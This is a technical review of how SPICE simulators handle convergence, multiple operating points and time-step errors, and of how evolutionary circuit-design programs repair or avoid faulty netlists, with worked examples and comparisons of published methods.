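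Simulators also put the conductance in different places. The free simulator Gnucap requires every node to have a conductance of at least GMIN to ground, according to *OPTIONS command* in GNU's manual. If Gnucap finds an open circuit that makes the matrix singular, it prints an error message, adds GMIN from the node to ground and continues. A node connected only to a current source that feeds it 1 picoampere would therefore read 1 volt in Gnucap. In ngspice the same node has no junction and so gets no GMIN, which leaves the contradictory equation of the previous section. Kundert notes that SPICE and Spectre also attach GMIN to transistors differently.

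His rule of thumb is that a GMIN large enough to help convergence is also large enough to harm accuracy. GMIN stepping avoids this problem by starting with a large conductance to ground, such as 0.01 siemens, which makes the circuit easy to solve. The simulator then reduces the conductance in stages, using each solution as the first guess for the next. SpiceSharp's *DC / Operating point analysis*, the documentation for an open-source simulator, distinguishes a version that raises only the junction conductances from a "diagonal" version that adds a resistor from every node to ground. When the stepping succeeds, the final answer no longer includes the extra conductance, though the ordinary GMIN remains.

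Source stepping starts with every source at zero, where all voltages and currents are close to zero as well, so the simulator has a reliable starting point. It then raises the sources gradually. In the diode circuit, plain Newton's method took about 170 iterations to go straight from 0 to 5 volts. Raising the source to 0.5 volts, then 1 volt and then 5 takes about 35 iterations in total, and no stage comes near the limit of 100.

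ngspice tries plain iteration first, then GMIN stepping, then source stepping. SIMetrix has five strategies, the last of which is pseudo-transient analysis: the simulator treats the search as a process in time and waits for the voltages to settle. SIMetrix's *DC Operating Point* describes it as the program's most powerful method but says that it fails if the circuit oscillates. *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator* adds that the capacitors introduced for the purpose can themselves turn a circuit into an oscillator.

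Iteration limits also apply to the stepping methods. According to SIMetrix, GMIN and source stepping often stop at the limit when they might have succeeded with more time. Raising the limit can help, but Kundert says that beyond about 1,000 iterations for a DC operating point, SPICE just takes longer to fail. Evolutionary programs that simulate millions of candidates are a strong case for low limits, so whether a circuit converges depends partly on the computing time available. It also depends on the simulator's age, because SPICE2 users had to switch source stepping on by hand, while later programs try such methods automatically.

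Ordinary circuits can also fail to converge. Christoph (2019), in *Convergence issues (gmin stepping failed)*, reported this in ngspice 31 with a varistor model from a manufacturer's library.

### Circuits with more than one answer

Some circuits have several operating points, all of which satisfy the equations exactly. Kundert's example is a latch, in which two inverters each drive the other's input. It stores one bit by holding its output at either the supply voltage or zero. The equations also have a third solution, with the output at half the supply voltage. A physical latch leaves that state at the slightest disturbance, but the DC equations don't include time, so they can't represent this instability. Kundert writes that the simulator is just as likely to find an unstable solution as a stable one.

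The number of solutions grows quickly. Researchers at Simon Fraser University used a special solver to find three operating points in a Schmitt trigger (a switching circuit that, like the latch, relies on positive feedback) and nine in a benchmark circuit with only four transistors. PSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, returns only one for each circuit. It returned all the others too when the researchers gave it first guesses close to each known solution.

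SPICE users can influence which solution the simulator finds with the .NODESET netlist line. ngspice holds the named nodes at the given voltages for a preliminary pass, then releases them and iterates to a true solution. Marking a transistor as OFF does much the same. Both options depend on the user knowing which state the circuit should be in. In an evolutionary run no one knows that, so every candidate gets the default initial guess, which for a circuit with nine solutions determines which one the program scores.

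An unstable operating point can produce a misleadingly good AC result. Suppose an amplifier stage with gain A feeds part of its output back to its input, so that a 1-volt signal at the input comes back as 1.1 volts. The small-signal formula gives an overall gain of A/(1 − 1.1) = −10A, ten times the size of the stage's own gain. AC analysis would return this number because it calculates the steady response to a small sine wave without checking whether the circuit stays at its operating point. A physical circuit would move to one of its limits and stop amplifying. Tighter tolerances would not help, since the answer solves the equations correctly. A transient simulation with a small disturbance would show the voltages drifting away from the operating point.

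In a DC sweep, SPICE normally starts each point from the solution at the previous point, so it tends to stay on one branch of solutions until that branch ends. If the circuit has two stable states over part of the input range, sweeping up and sweeping down can produce different curves, and a score based on one direction is little evidence of how the circuit behaves in the other.

Source stepping can fail for the same reason. The patent *Artificial parameter homotopy methods for the dc operating point problem* says that the method is not always robust when a circuit has multiple operating points. As the supply rises, the branch of solutions the simulator is following may bend back and disappear. The nearest remaining solution can then be volts away, which makes the previous answer a poor first guess.

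### Errors from steps in time

Transient analysis adds errors because the simulator computes voltages only at separate moments and estimates what capacitors and inductors do in between. Shorter steps are more accurate but make the simulation slower, as SIMetrix's *Accuracy and Integration Methods* explains. SPICE therefore estimates the error of each step from how sharply the waveform bends, shortens the step if the estimate is too high, and lengthens it where the waveform is smooth. SPICE also runs Newton's method at every step, which ngspice limits to 10 iterations by default. If the method doesn't converge, SPICE retries with a shorter step, and it aborts the simulation if the step becomes too small.

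A setting called TRTOL controls how strictly SPICE treats its error estimate. Vogt and colleagues describe it as the factor by which SPICE overestimates the true error, and the ngspice default is 7. LTspice, a widely used free simulator, defaults to 2 because, according to its help text, this makes artifacts in the waveforms extremely unlikely. ngspice lowers TRTOL to 1 if the netlist contains certain extended components whose names begin with A, so a mutation that added one such component would change the time steps for the entire circuit.

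By default, ngspice uses the trapezoidal rule, which assumes that over each step the average rate of change is the mean of the rates at the start and the end. Consider a capacitor that discharges through a resistor with time constant τ, so that its voltage falls to 37% in a time τ. With steps of length h, the rule multiplies the voltage at each step by:

(1 − h/2τ) / (1 + h/2τ)

For h = 0.1τ the factor is 0.9048, which agrees with the exact value to four digits. For h = 10τ it is −0.667, so the simulated voltage of a capacitor that starts at 1 volt goes to −0.667, 0.444 and −0.296 volts in the first three steps. The true voltage is almost zero after the first step and never changes sign. For h = 100τ the factor is −0.96, and the false oscillation lasts for dozens of steps.

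Step control usually prevents this while the capacitor is discharging, because the simulator takes short steps when the waveform is steep. The problem can arise later, if something changes abruptly once the waveform is flat and the steps have grown long. NI's *Numerical Oscillations* lists the common triggers as sudden changes in an inductor's current, a capacitor's voltage, or the conductance of a device such as a switch. It warns that in extreme cases the ringing makes the results incorrect.

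The two standard remedies are to switch to the Gear method or to add damping. Most SPICE programs offer Gear as their other integration method, as Analog Devices' *SPICE Differentiation* notes. In ngspice, users can add damping by lowering the XMU setting slightly from 0.5, for instance to 0.495. For very long steps, this changes the factor from −1 to −0.98, so the ringing falls to about 14% of its original size after a hundred steps. Vogt and colleagues caution that too much damping can make a circuit that really oscillates look stable.

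Both errors could mislead an evolutionary program. If the target is an oscillator, a circuit that does nothing might get partial credit for false ringing. If the target is a stable amplifier, heavy damping might hide an oscillation that should have ruled a candidate out. False ringing reverses direction at every time step, so changing the step length changes its frequency, but not that of a real oscillation.

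### Why random wiring should meet these cases more often

Vogt and colleagues write that when DC analysis fails to converge, the cause is usually an error in the connections, the component values or the model parameters. Non-convergence is therefore a useful hint that a designer may have made a typing mistake. In an evolutionary run, mutation arbitrarily changes connections and values in every generation, so the method itself produces the usual causes of failure.

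They also write that circuits with positive feedback will probably not converge in DC analysis unless the user supplies an OFF or .NODESET hint. Designers use positive feedback deliberately, in latches and oscillators, and can provide the hint. Random wiring creates it by accident whenever a chain of transistors loops back to its own start without inverting the signal overall. Such a loop can also give the circuit several operating points, and an evolved circuit has no designer who knows which one is intended.

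Biasing is probably the largest difference between engineered and random circuits. An engineer plans a current for each transistor, so conductances much larger than GMIN set the voltages at the important nodes. In a random circuit, many transistors are off because nothing turns them on, and a picoampere can noticeably change the voltage at the nodes between them. Random component values can also put a very short time constant in a much slower circuit, which produces false ringing.

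This argument is based on how the solver works, not on measured failure rates. It is consistent with Koza and colleagues' report that SPICE could not simulate most of their first-generation circuits, but that count includes both structural faults and failures to converge. Circuit size is a reason to doubt the argument, since Kundert says that convergence is especially troublesome in large circuits, and most evolved circuits have a few dozen components, far fewer than many industrial designs. A fair test would take random and human-designed circuits of the same size, remove those with structural faults, and compare how many of the rest fail to converge or give different answers when the settings change.

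## How were faulty netlists repaired before simulation?

A program that generates a faulty netlist can discard it, give it a poor score, or change it until the simulator can solve it. Shi, Minku and Yao (2022), in *A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits*, sort earlier work into these three groups and object that discarding may limit the variety of the initial population. Repair avoids that loss. A working filter with an extra resistor connected at only one end behaves exactly like the same filter without the resistor, and after a repair both get the same score. But the simulator then evaluates a different circuit from the one evolution produced.

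### Koza's cleaning procedure

Koza, Bennett and colleagues published a repair procedure in a 1997 IEEE journal paper on eight evolved circuits. It edits the netlist after the evolved program has finished growing the circuit and before SPICE simulates it. The following invented example includes at least one element that each step would change. W1 is a plain wire, which can remain in the circuit if Koza's growth instructions do not turn it into a component.

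```
V1   in   0     1
RS   in   a     1k
W1   a    b     (wire)
R1   b    c     400
R2   c    out   600
C1   b    m     1n
C2   m    0     1n
C3   m    out   1n
L1   out  d     10m
R3   d    e     1k
R4   x    y     1k
C4   x    y     1n
RL   out  0     1k
```

1. The program removes each wire and merges the two nodes it joined. W1 disappears, and "b" becomes "a" in the lines for R1 and C1.
2. It deletes dangling components. Nothing else touches R3 at "e", so R3 goes. That leaves L1 dangling at "d", so the program has to look again and delete L1 as well.
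3. It deletes isolated parts. R4 and C4 connect only to each other.
4. It adds a very large resistor, for example 1 gigaohm (a billion ohms), from ground to any node without a DC path. Only capacitors touch "m", so "m" gets one.
5. It combines like components in series or parallel, which saves simulation time. R1 and R2 become one resistor of 1,000 ohms, and node "c" disappears.

Thirteen lines have become eight:

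```
V1   in   0     1
RS   in   a     1k
R1   a    out   1k
C1   a    m     1n
C2   m    0     1n
C3   m    out   1n
RG   m    0     1G
RL   out  0     1k
```

SPICE can now find the operating point, with 1/3 volt at "out" and 0 volts at "m".

Most of these repairs are harmless. No current flows through L1 or R3, so deleting them changes no other voltage, and R4 and C4 could not affect the output. Combining ideal resistors is exact apart from rounding. Deleting a transistor with one unconnected terminal can change the circuit, however, because the transistor may still carry current between the other two.

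RG is different because it is a new component. Whether a circuit gets one can depend on the order of the steps. Without C3, the capacitors C1 and C2 would be in series with nothing else connected at "m". A program that combined them first would get a single 0.5-nanofarad capacitor and need no resistor, but one that added the resistor first could no longer combine them.

### Does the gigaohm resistor change the answer?

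Koza and colleagues say the added resistor has no significant electrical effect. That is true of the output in the example above. At 1 hertz, RG changes the voltage at "out" by less than a microvolt, because 1,000-ohm resistors set that voltage and only a few billionths of an ampere flow through the capacitors.

The claim is easier to break if the voltage of interest is at the repaired node itself. Take two equal capacitors in series across a 1-volt sine-wave source, with 1 gigaohm from the middle node to ground. (This is a constructed example, not a fault found in one of Koza's circuits.) Without the resistor, the middle node carries 0.5 volts at every frequency above zero. With a resistor R and two capacitors of value C, the amplitude at frequency f is:

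|V| = 2πfRC / √(1 + (4πfRC)²)

| Each capacitor | Amplitude at 1 Hz | Amplitude at 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nF | 0.498 V | 0.500 V |
| 100 pF | 0.391 V | 0.500 V |
| 10 pF | 0.062 V | 0.500 V |
| 1 pF | 0.006 V | 0.498 V |

At 1 hertz, the lowest frequency in Koza's lowpass filter test, a 1-nanofarad capacitor has an impedance of 159 million ohms. This is well below the repair resistor's 1 billion ohms, so little of the current flows through the resistor. A 1-picofarad capacitor has an impedance of 159 billion ohms, so nearly all the current flows to ground through the resistor instead. To keep the amplitude error below 1% at 1 hertz, the capacitors at the node must add up to at least about 1.1 nanofarads.

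Even so, the claim probably holds for most of those filters. The fixed load resistor gives the output node a DC path, so the procedure never adds a gigaohm resistor there. A conventional lowpass ladder, with inductors in series and capacitors to ground, has a DC path at every node through its inductors and needs no repair. The added resistor matters more where a repaired node connects to something that responds to its voltage without loading it, such as the gate of a field-effect transistor.

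A larger resistor would reduce the error. With 1 trillion ohms, the pair of 1-picofarad capacitors gives 0.498 volts at 1 hertz. But that resistor's conductance is close to ngspice's pivot threshold, while a gigaohm resistor's is 10,000 times the threshold. Parish (2010), in *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits*, concludes that no single GMIN suits every circuit an evolutionary program produces. The right value for the repair resistor also seems to depend on the circuit.

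The resistor can also make an unsolvable netlist solvable but produce an absurd voltage. For example, if a current source feeds 1 microampere into a node that otherwise connects only to capacitors, the repaired node sits at 1,000 volts.

### Connecting loose ends instead of deleting them

Parish's doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham describes a program that builds circuits from trees of instructions similar to Koza's. He criticises Koza's method for producing parts that may be useless, such as resistors connected at only one end, and transistors with loose terminals, which may make a circuit behave erratically. His own program connects every loose terminal in a step he calls circuit finalisation.

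Loose terminals arise in his system because each instruction treats its input as a network with two connection points, but a transistor has at least three terminals. The program lists the spare terminals, each with a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the evolved tree, and connects them once the tree is complete. A terminal with a number below 0.5 goes to a permitted node in the fixed part of the circuit, such as ground or a power supply, and one with a number above 0.5 goes to an available point in the evolved part. The number also determines which node or point is used.

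This makes the repair heritable, since a child that inherits a transistor from its parent normally inherits the number too. The connection may still change, because the list of available points depends on the rest of the circuit. A crossover elsewhere in the tree could connect the same terminal to a different node.

Parish also lets the user mark nodes in the fixed part for termination by "a large resistor" if only one component touches them after finalisation. Koza instead adds a resistor when a node has no DC path. Under Parish's rule, a marked node that joins two capacitors would get no resistor, and SPICE's matrix would still have a zero row.

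Shi and colleagues repair the evolved tree itself. Its branches end in node numbers, and two components connect when they share a number. The program first checks that every node of the fixed circuit appears in the tree. In their example, node 1 is missing, so the program picks one of seven dispensable entries at random and changes it to 1. It then looks for numbers that appear only once, which indicate loose terminals, and finds 4, 11, 10, 13 and 14. It changes 11 to 4 and 13 to 10, which connects four of the terminals in two pairs, and changes 14 to 8, which connects the fifth to an existing node.

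With this method the program scores the same circuit that it stores, with no hidden component. However, the rewiring is arbitrary, so a random replacement can break a connection that a good parent circuit needed. The check has the same gap as the two-pin rule of Gençer and colleagues, because a node where two capacitors meet appears twice and passes. Counting also cannot establish whether two terminals belong to different components.

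A NASA system described in Tech Briefs, a magazine about the agency's technology, needs only one connection of this kind. It builds a circuit from a list of byte codes, starting at the input. Each component runs from the current node to an existing node or a new one, and a new node becomes the starting point for the next component. Every new node therefore gets a second component, except possibly the last, which the program wires to the output. This prevents branches with unconnected ends, but a node still has no DC path if both its components are capacitors.

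Shi and colleagues also mention a repair closer to Koza's. According to their survey, Claudio Mattiussi's system, which encodes circuits as strings, attaches a large resistor to dangling terminals so that the simulation can run. A resistor to ground provides a DC path for a terminal that touches nothing else. Like Parish's rule, though, this repair misses a node where two capacitors meet, because neither terminal is dangling.

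Another approach is current-flow analysis, which traces where current can flow. Parish reports that a program by Sripramong uses it to find and remove redundant components, which shortens simulations but is in his view "perhaps somewhat against the spirit" of genetic algorithms. *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* (Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes, 2024) describes what is almost certainly the same program, but says that the analysis identifies and corrects faulty designs before simulation. This implies more intervention, because removing a part that carries no current may leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged, while correcting a design changes what the simulator scores.

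### Loops of sources and inductors

None of these procedures checks for loops of voltage sources and inductors. One reason may be that the evolved part of a circuit often contains no voltage sources. Parish's list of available components includes resistors, capacitors, inductors, diodes, transistors and user-defined subcircuits, while the supplies are in the fixed part. Two sources can then conflict only if the evolved wiring connects them.

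The larger gap in these repairs is loops of inductors. Koza's last step replaces two parallel inductors with one, which happens to remove the simplest such loop and the undetermined current that could circulate in it. The step does not help with a ring of three inductors if other components connect at each corner, because no two of the inductors are then in series or parallel. Minyard's filter, for which ngspice reported a singular matrix, contained a ring of three inductors.

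Koza's wire removal can also expose a loop. If evolved wires join a power supply to ground, merging their nodes puts both terminals of the supply on the same node, and the circuit equations have no solution. Adding a resistor to ground cannot fix this. Parish's finalisation could cause the same problem by giving an inductor's loose end the wrong node number, which would connect the inductor between a supply and ground.

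Repairing a loop is harder than repairing a floating node because the right change depends on what the loop contains. The small series resistance that fixes a ring of inductors would let a very large current flow between two unequal voltage sources in parallel. A program could delete one of two parallel sources if they were equal, but if their voltages differed it would have to choose which to keep. Rejecting the candidate is better in that case, because the netlist is contradictory and any repair would produce a different design.

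### Programs that leave the netlist as it is

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues in Lisbon send every candidate to ngspice and describe no repair of faulty netlists, so the simulator and the scoring rule have to handle structural faults. Their amplifiers consist of field-effect transistors and resistors, where a missing DC path mainly affects nodes that join only gates. The lack of repair therefore probably causes fewer problems than it would in a search for filters with many capacitors.

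Selection removes useless components. The fitness includes a small penalty for the number of components in a circuit, and the program weights this penalty more heavily as the best circuits improve and again in later phases of the run. In one run, the best circuit grew to 37 components and ended with 10. The paper argues that the search needs the extra components early on, when a heavy penalty would prevent it from reaching a useful solution.

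Removing components through selection is slower than Koza's deletion step, which removes a loose resistor in one pass. But selection can also remove a component that carries current and contributes nothing useful, which a structural check would keep. The netlist must also simulate successfully after each removal, so ngspice has scored the final version.

*SPICEMixer* uses pruning as one of its operations on netlists, but leaves merging redundant lines to future work. Merging is harder for transistors than for resistors because the program has to adjust their sizes, for instance by adding the widths of parallel transistors that have the same length. Koza's combining step addresses the same redundancy to shorten the simulation, whereas the merging that *SPICEMixer* proposes would clean up the design itself.

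To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know how the program handled faulty netlists, because the same evolved circuit could get a different score under each method. Koza and colleagues state their repair rule and give an example resistor value. Parish sets out finalisation step by step, and Shi and colleagues illustrate their renumbering with a worked example. If a paper says only that its program simulates each candidate, a reader cannot tell whether a floating node leads to a poor score, an added resistor or a new connection.

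### When a design depends on its repair

Koza's program edits the netlist, but evolution acts on the tree of instructions that produced it. A tree that produces a floating node will produce it again in the next generation, and the cleaning step will again add a resistor. If the resistor raises the score, the tree can spread through the population without containing any instruction for a resistor.

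The two 1-picofarad capacitors show how this could happen. Without the repair, they form only a voltage divider. With it, the amplitude at the middle node rises from 0.006 volts at 1 hertz to 0.498 volts at 1,000 hertz, as in a highpass filter. If a transistor gate passed this voltage on to the output, a search for a highpass filter would reward the circuit. Mutations could then tune the filter by changing the capacitors, since the repair resistor stays fixed. Repeating the simulation with a 10-gigaohm resistor would reveal the dependence on the repair, because the amplitude at 1 hertz would rise about tenfold.

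A circuit's dependence on the repair can be harder to find at DC. Suppose a signal reaches the gate of an n-channel transistor through a capacitor, and nothing else is connected to the gate. The transistor's source terminal is at −2 volts, and the transistor conducts when its gate is at least 1 volt above that terminal. The repair's 1-gigaohm resistor holds the gate at 0 volts, so the transistor conducts and can amplify. If the rule tied floating nodes to the −2-volt supply instead, the transistor would be off. Raising the resistance to 10 gigaohms would leave the gate at 0 volts, because no steady current flows through the resistor. To reveal the dependence, a test would have to connect the resistor to a different voltage or remove it.

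A design that depends on its repair can still be useful. Engineers routinely add a resistor to set the voltage of a gate, and the amplifier in the ngspice tutorial has one at its output for a similar reason. If the published netlist includes the added resistor, a reader can simulate the circuit that was scored and decide whether to keep the resistor or replace it with one of a more practical value. A circuit taken from the evolved tree or from the netlist before cleaning lacks this resistor, which its performance depends on.

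Deletion carries a smaller risk because it adds nothing for a design to depend on. But if the program measures a circuit's size only after cleaning, loose components can accumulate in the tree without penalty, and a later crossover can reconnect them. With Parish's finalisation and the renumbering by Shi and colleagues, the connections that a design needs appear in the circuit that is simulated, so a reader can inspect them. The exception is Parish's terminating resistor, which can become a hidden part of a design, as Koza's can.

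## Can the encoding prevent faulty netlists, and does that improve the search?

A program that never generates a faulty netlist doesn't need to repair netlists or rely on a hidden resistor. Whether a program can avoid faulty netlists depends on its encoding (the form in which it stores a circuit) and on how it edits that form. If the run starts with sound circuits and every edit to a sound circuit produces another sound circuit, every candidate will be sound.

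Most encodings that try to prevent faulty netlists count the connections at each node. This count is easy to maintain because an edit changes it only at the nodes involved. But SPICE's structural faults are missing paths to ground and closed loops, which depend on the whole circuit. A rule about single nodes therefore prevents only some of them.

### Growth instructions that leave no loose ends

Koza's growth instructions keep two or three connections at each ordinary node. The series instruction, for example, replaces a component with a chain of the component, a wire and a copy of the component, so each of the two new nodes joins two parts. Deleting a component removes a connection at both ends, which could leave a node with only one. Koza's deletion instruction, SAFE_CUT, removes a component only if three connections meet at each end, so that two remain.

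This prevents loose ends but not missing DC paths. Suppose two capacitors and a resistor meet at a node, and the resistor's other end also has three connections. SAFE_CUT can remove the resistor, leaving the node connected only to capacitors. The series instruction can create the same fault when applied to a capacitor. Turning the wire between the two copies into a resistor does not help, because the capacitors still cut off the resistor and both its nodes from ground. Only a branch added later can fix the fault. The parallel instruction also creates a fault when it turns one inductor into a loop of two. Koza's program therefore still needed the gigaohm resistor and the merging step of its cleaning procedure. That procedure also deletes dangling components, so the growth instructions presumably produced some of those.

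SAFE_CUT can also split a circuit. If a single resistor joins two rings of components, three connections meet at each of its ends, and removing it isolates the ring that has no other link to ground.

The NASA system from Tech Briefs, which Jason Lohn and Silvano Colombano developed, relies on the order of construction instead. Each component starts from the current node, so almost any list of instructions builds a connected circuit, and mutation and crossover can cut and splice the lists without checking the result. The encoding still allows nodes that touch only capacitors. It also allows inductor loops, for example when two consecutive instructions each place an inductor from the current node to ground.

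This encoding cannot represent every circuit, because the only existing nodes a new component can run to are the previous node, ground, the input and the output. Lohn and Colombano accepted this limit because the encoding still covers many of the topologies that engineers use.

### The Turtle algorithm

Researchers at the University of Heidelberg evolved circuits on a chip and measured the voltages directly. The chip has 256 cells, each with one transistor of adjustable size and a set of electronic switches. The switches connect the transistor's terminals to the cell's four sides, to the supply or to ground, and can also link the sides to each other as wiring.

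Floating nodes cause no failed evaluations on such a chip, because a physical node always has some voltage, but they can cause failures when the circuit is simulated elsewhere. Trefzer (2006), in *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, explains that a node that looks unconnected on the chip is still attached to switches that are off. A netlist of the transistors alone omits these switches, so the simulation can fail. Including all the switching circuitry avoids this, but simulating a large circuit then takes up to a day.

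Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, in *New Genetic Operators to Facilitate Understanding of Evolved Transistor Circuits*, therefore designed an algorithm that leaves no loose ends. They named it Turtle after the cursor that draws lines in turtle graphics. Its mutation picks a random node on the side of a cell and draws a wire from it. If the wire reaches a node that already has another connection, the mutation ends. If it reaches an empty node, the algorithm continues from there. If it reaches a transistor, the two remaining terminals become loose ends, and the algorithm draws a wire from each. The same routine can run in reverse, deleting wires until no loose end remains.

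Crossover copies a rectangular block of cells from one circuit into another, which usually cuts wires at the block's edge. The algorithm then draws a new wire from every edge node that has only one connection. A different crossover switches on every connection that either parent has, which cannot create a loose end if neither parent has one.

Turtle's published rule again counts connections, and it allows a wire to end at a node where it meets just one other gate. Turtle therefore does not exclude two transistor gates connected only to each other, which Trefzer names in his thesis as a cause of failed simulations.

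Trefzer and colleagues compared Turtle with an ordinary algorithm that switches connections at random. The tasks were three logic gates and a comparator, a circuit whose output shows which of two voltages is higher. Each algorithm ran 30 times per task, with 50 candidates over 20,000 generations. Their final scores were similar, though the ordinary algorithm did slightly better on the OR gate. Neither solved XOR, the hardest gate. But Turtle's logic gates used about a quarter as many transistors as the ordinary algorithm's, and its comparators about a third as many. Both algorithms penalised large circuits once the circuits performed well, so the penalty alone does not explain the difference.

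When Trefzer and colleagues simulated the Turtle circuits in SPICE, about 30% of the logic gates did not work at all, although the best circuits behaved much as they did on the chip. The netlists used basic transistor models and average values for the switch resistances, so the failures may have come from missing detail rather than from the solver. A netlist without loose ends made it possible to test the circuits off the chip but did not ensure that they would work in simulation.

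### Crossover between lines of a netlist

*SPICEMixer* uses the netlist itself as the encoding, so it accepts any component that SPICE accepts. Before combining two netlists, the program puts them into a standard form. It names each net (node) as an input, output, supply or internal net, numbers the internal nets from zero, and sorts the lines so that components with similar roles tend to have similar positions. Crossover then goes through both netlists together and, at each position, keeps the line from the first parent, the second, both or neither, with equal probability.

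This often creates loose ends. Suppose an internal net joins two transistors in one parent. Each transistor's line has a 50% chance of surviving, so half the time exactly one survives and its terminal is left alone on the net. The other parent may supply another terminal, because its internal nets have the same names. If both parents have a "net_internal_0", for instance, the child will join whatever was connected to either one, even if the two nets were unrelated.

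Mutation uses the same procedure with a randomly generated netlist as the second parent, but keeps about 70% of the lines from the good circuit. Pruning merges two component lines into one by choosing each entry from either line, which can also leave a terminal unconnected.

Loose ends survive into the published results. One of the tasks in *SPICEMixer* is to classify iris flowers into three species. Four measurements of a flower arrive as input voltages, and the highest of three output voltages indicates the species. The circuit that did best on the validation flowers has ten transistors and four internal nets with only one terminal each. Two of these are the source and drain of a single transistor, which therefore does nothing useful. The other two are transistor gates:

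```
X6   net_internal_1   net_internal_5   net_output_0   0              (n-channel)
X7   net_internal_1   net_internal_6   net_output_2   net_supply_0   (p-channel)
```

The second net on each line is the gate, and neither "net_internal_5" nor "net_internal_6" appears anywhere else in the netlist. Both transistors lead to an output, and their gate voltages determine how well they conduct, but no connection to another component sets those voltages. The simulator has to get a starting value another way, such as from a leakage term in the transistor model or one of its fallback methods. The circuit with the best training score has one such gate among its 20 transistors.

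Both circuits classified 89% of the test flowers correctly. It is unclear how much this accuracy depends on the floating gates. Repeating the simulation with each gate tied first to ground and then to the supply would show this, but *SPICEMixer* reports no such test. It also does not specify which structural checks were active for this task.

### Safe pins in SPECS

*SPECS* (July 2026), from an overlapping group of authors, applies a connection rule to every change in wiring. Its encoding has three kinds of entries. A component entry holds a component's type and values, a net entry says whether a net is internal or external, and a connection entry attaches one pin of one component to one net.

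Under the rule of Gençer and colleagues, an internal net needs at least two pins, but an input, output, supply or ground net is floating only if it has none, because the test circuit already connects something to it. The output, for example, is connected to ground through a 1,000-ohm load resistor.

A choice of pin is "safe" if the edit would leave no net floating. The program picks at random among the safe pins, and if there are none, it picks from all pins. Two of the structural edits create new internal nets:

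- Adding a component may leave the existing wiring alone, or it may detach one or two existing pins. Each detached pin then shares a new internal net with a pin of the new component, and the component's remaining pins go to random existing nets.
- Splitting a net moves at least two of its pins to a new internal net. An internal net must have at least four pins, so that both halves keep two.

After each edit, the program removes empty nets. If an internal net has only one pin left, the program attaches that pin to another existing net and removes the old net. Crossover doesn't need this cleanup because the child inherits all its wiring from the fitter parent.

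If two resistors, R1 and R2, are in series between the input and the output, deleting R2 leaves R1 with a loose end. Koza's cleaning would delete R1 as well. SPECS would instead move the loose end to another net, perhaps the 15-volt supply, in which case R1 would connect the supply to the input. SPECS simulates the circuit as stored, but deleting a component can also change how the remaining ones are connected.

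Two pins on a net do not guarantee a DC path, although Gençer and colleagues write that the rules keep every circuit "electrically valid". They propose adding capacitors in future work, and the program could then create the fault in a single edit. Suppose a capacitor runs from the input to the output, and the program adds a second one by detaching the first capacitor's pin from the output and joining it to a pin of the new capacitor on a new internal net. That net has exactly two pins but no DC path. If the new capacitor's other pin connects to the output, the two capacitors are in series, which the rule allows.

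Resistors alone can also create a fault that the rule misses. Suppose three resistors form a ring on internal nets a, b and c, and a fourth links a to the output. If the program deletes the fourth resistor, each net in the ring still has two pins, so the cleanup does nothing. The ring is now isolated from ground, so the matrix is singular. The rule also misses a net that joins only two switched-off transistors.

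The table compares the encodings. Its last column lists faults that the published rules allow, not faults that researchers have counted.

| Encoding | What the rule ensures | Faults that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Koza's growth instructions | Two or three connections at ordinary nodes | Nodes that touch only capacitors; inductor loops; isolated parts after a cut |
| Lohn and Colombano's instruction list | A connected circuit, with the last node wired to the output | Nodes that touch only capacitors; inductor loops |
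| Turtle (Trefzer and colleagues) | No wire or terminal ends at an otherwise empty node | Nodes that touch only transistor gates |
| *SPICEMixer* | Consistent names and order, with optional checks on random netlists | Loose ends, isolated parts and missing DC paths |
| SPECS (Gençer and colleagues) | At least two pins on every internal net | Isolated parts; nodes that touch only capacitors, if the library includes them |

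An encoding could guarantee a DC path by always linking every node to ground through resistors, inductors or other conducting parts. It would have to check the whole circuit after each edit, but tracing connections takes far less time than a simulation. The guarantee would also exclude some useful circuits, such as the capacitive divider.

### The test on a NAND gate

The optional checks in *SPICEMixer* come from an earlier program by the same group. *GraCo* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2024) describes four of them: every input and output must connect to a component, every input must have a path to every output, no net may float, and no part may be isolated. The floating-net check is again mainly a count, since an internal net passes if it has two terminals. The program can apply a check during generation, by not letting generation end until the circuit passes, or afterward, by discarding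 a failed circuit and trying again up to a set number of times.

*SPICEMixer* tests these checks on a NAND gate, a logic gate whose output is low only when both inputs are high. It compares eleven conditions, with three runs each: no checks, each of the four checks alone during or after generation, and all four together during or after. A perfect score is 1, and each run's result is the gap between 1 and its best score. A gap below 1/15, or about 0.067, means the circuit produces the right voltages within the power limit and can fall short only on speed.

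Without checks, all three runs succeeded, and the largest gap was 0.00000066. With checks, the worst of the three runs in each condition had these gaps:

| Check | During generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs connected | 0.067 (failed) | 0.00019 |
| Path from inputs to outputs | 0.00000054 | 0.00000018 |
| No floating nets | 0.067 (failed) | 0.067 (failed) |
| No isolated parts | 0.067 (failed) | 0.067 (failed) |
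| All four | 0.00000012 | 0.00000012 |

The other two runs succeeded in every condition, so 28 of the 33 runs found a working gate. All five failures occurred with a single check switched on.

Three runs without checks are too few to show that the floating-net check hurts the search. If the checks made no difference and the five failures fell at random among the 33 runs, those three runs would all have succeeded with a probability of about 60%. Three successes out of three are also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. An experiment would need about 75 runs per condition to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 5% and 20%.

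The results also don't consistently show that the checks harm the search. All six runs with all four checks succeeded, but if single checks obstructed the search, all four together should obstruct it at least as much. The average scores over whole runs also overlap, ranging from 0.79 to 0.89 without checks and from 0.76 to 0.86 with the floating-net check during generation.

The differences among successful runs mean even less. Many are small whole multiples of 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006), the spacing of single-precision numbers just below 1, so the program apparently stored its scores in that format. Differences of 0.00000006 and 0.00000012 are therefore one rounding step apart.

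A more basic limitation is that the published algorithm mentions the checks only for the generator of random netlists, which supplies the starting population and the random partner in mutation. It describes no check on the offspring of crossover, mutation or pruning. If the program follows that description, the experiment tested the effect of checking the randomly generated netlists, not of restricting the whole search to sound circuits.

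Uhlich and colleagues had already tried the checks with random generation, which does not use earlier scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score of the random circuits rose from −0.43 to −0.13 when all four checks ran after generation, but it did not rise when all four ran during generation. The best circuit did not improve, with a gap of about 0.13 in every run with or without the checks. The checks removed many bad candidates, but good ones were still too rare for this to matter.

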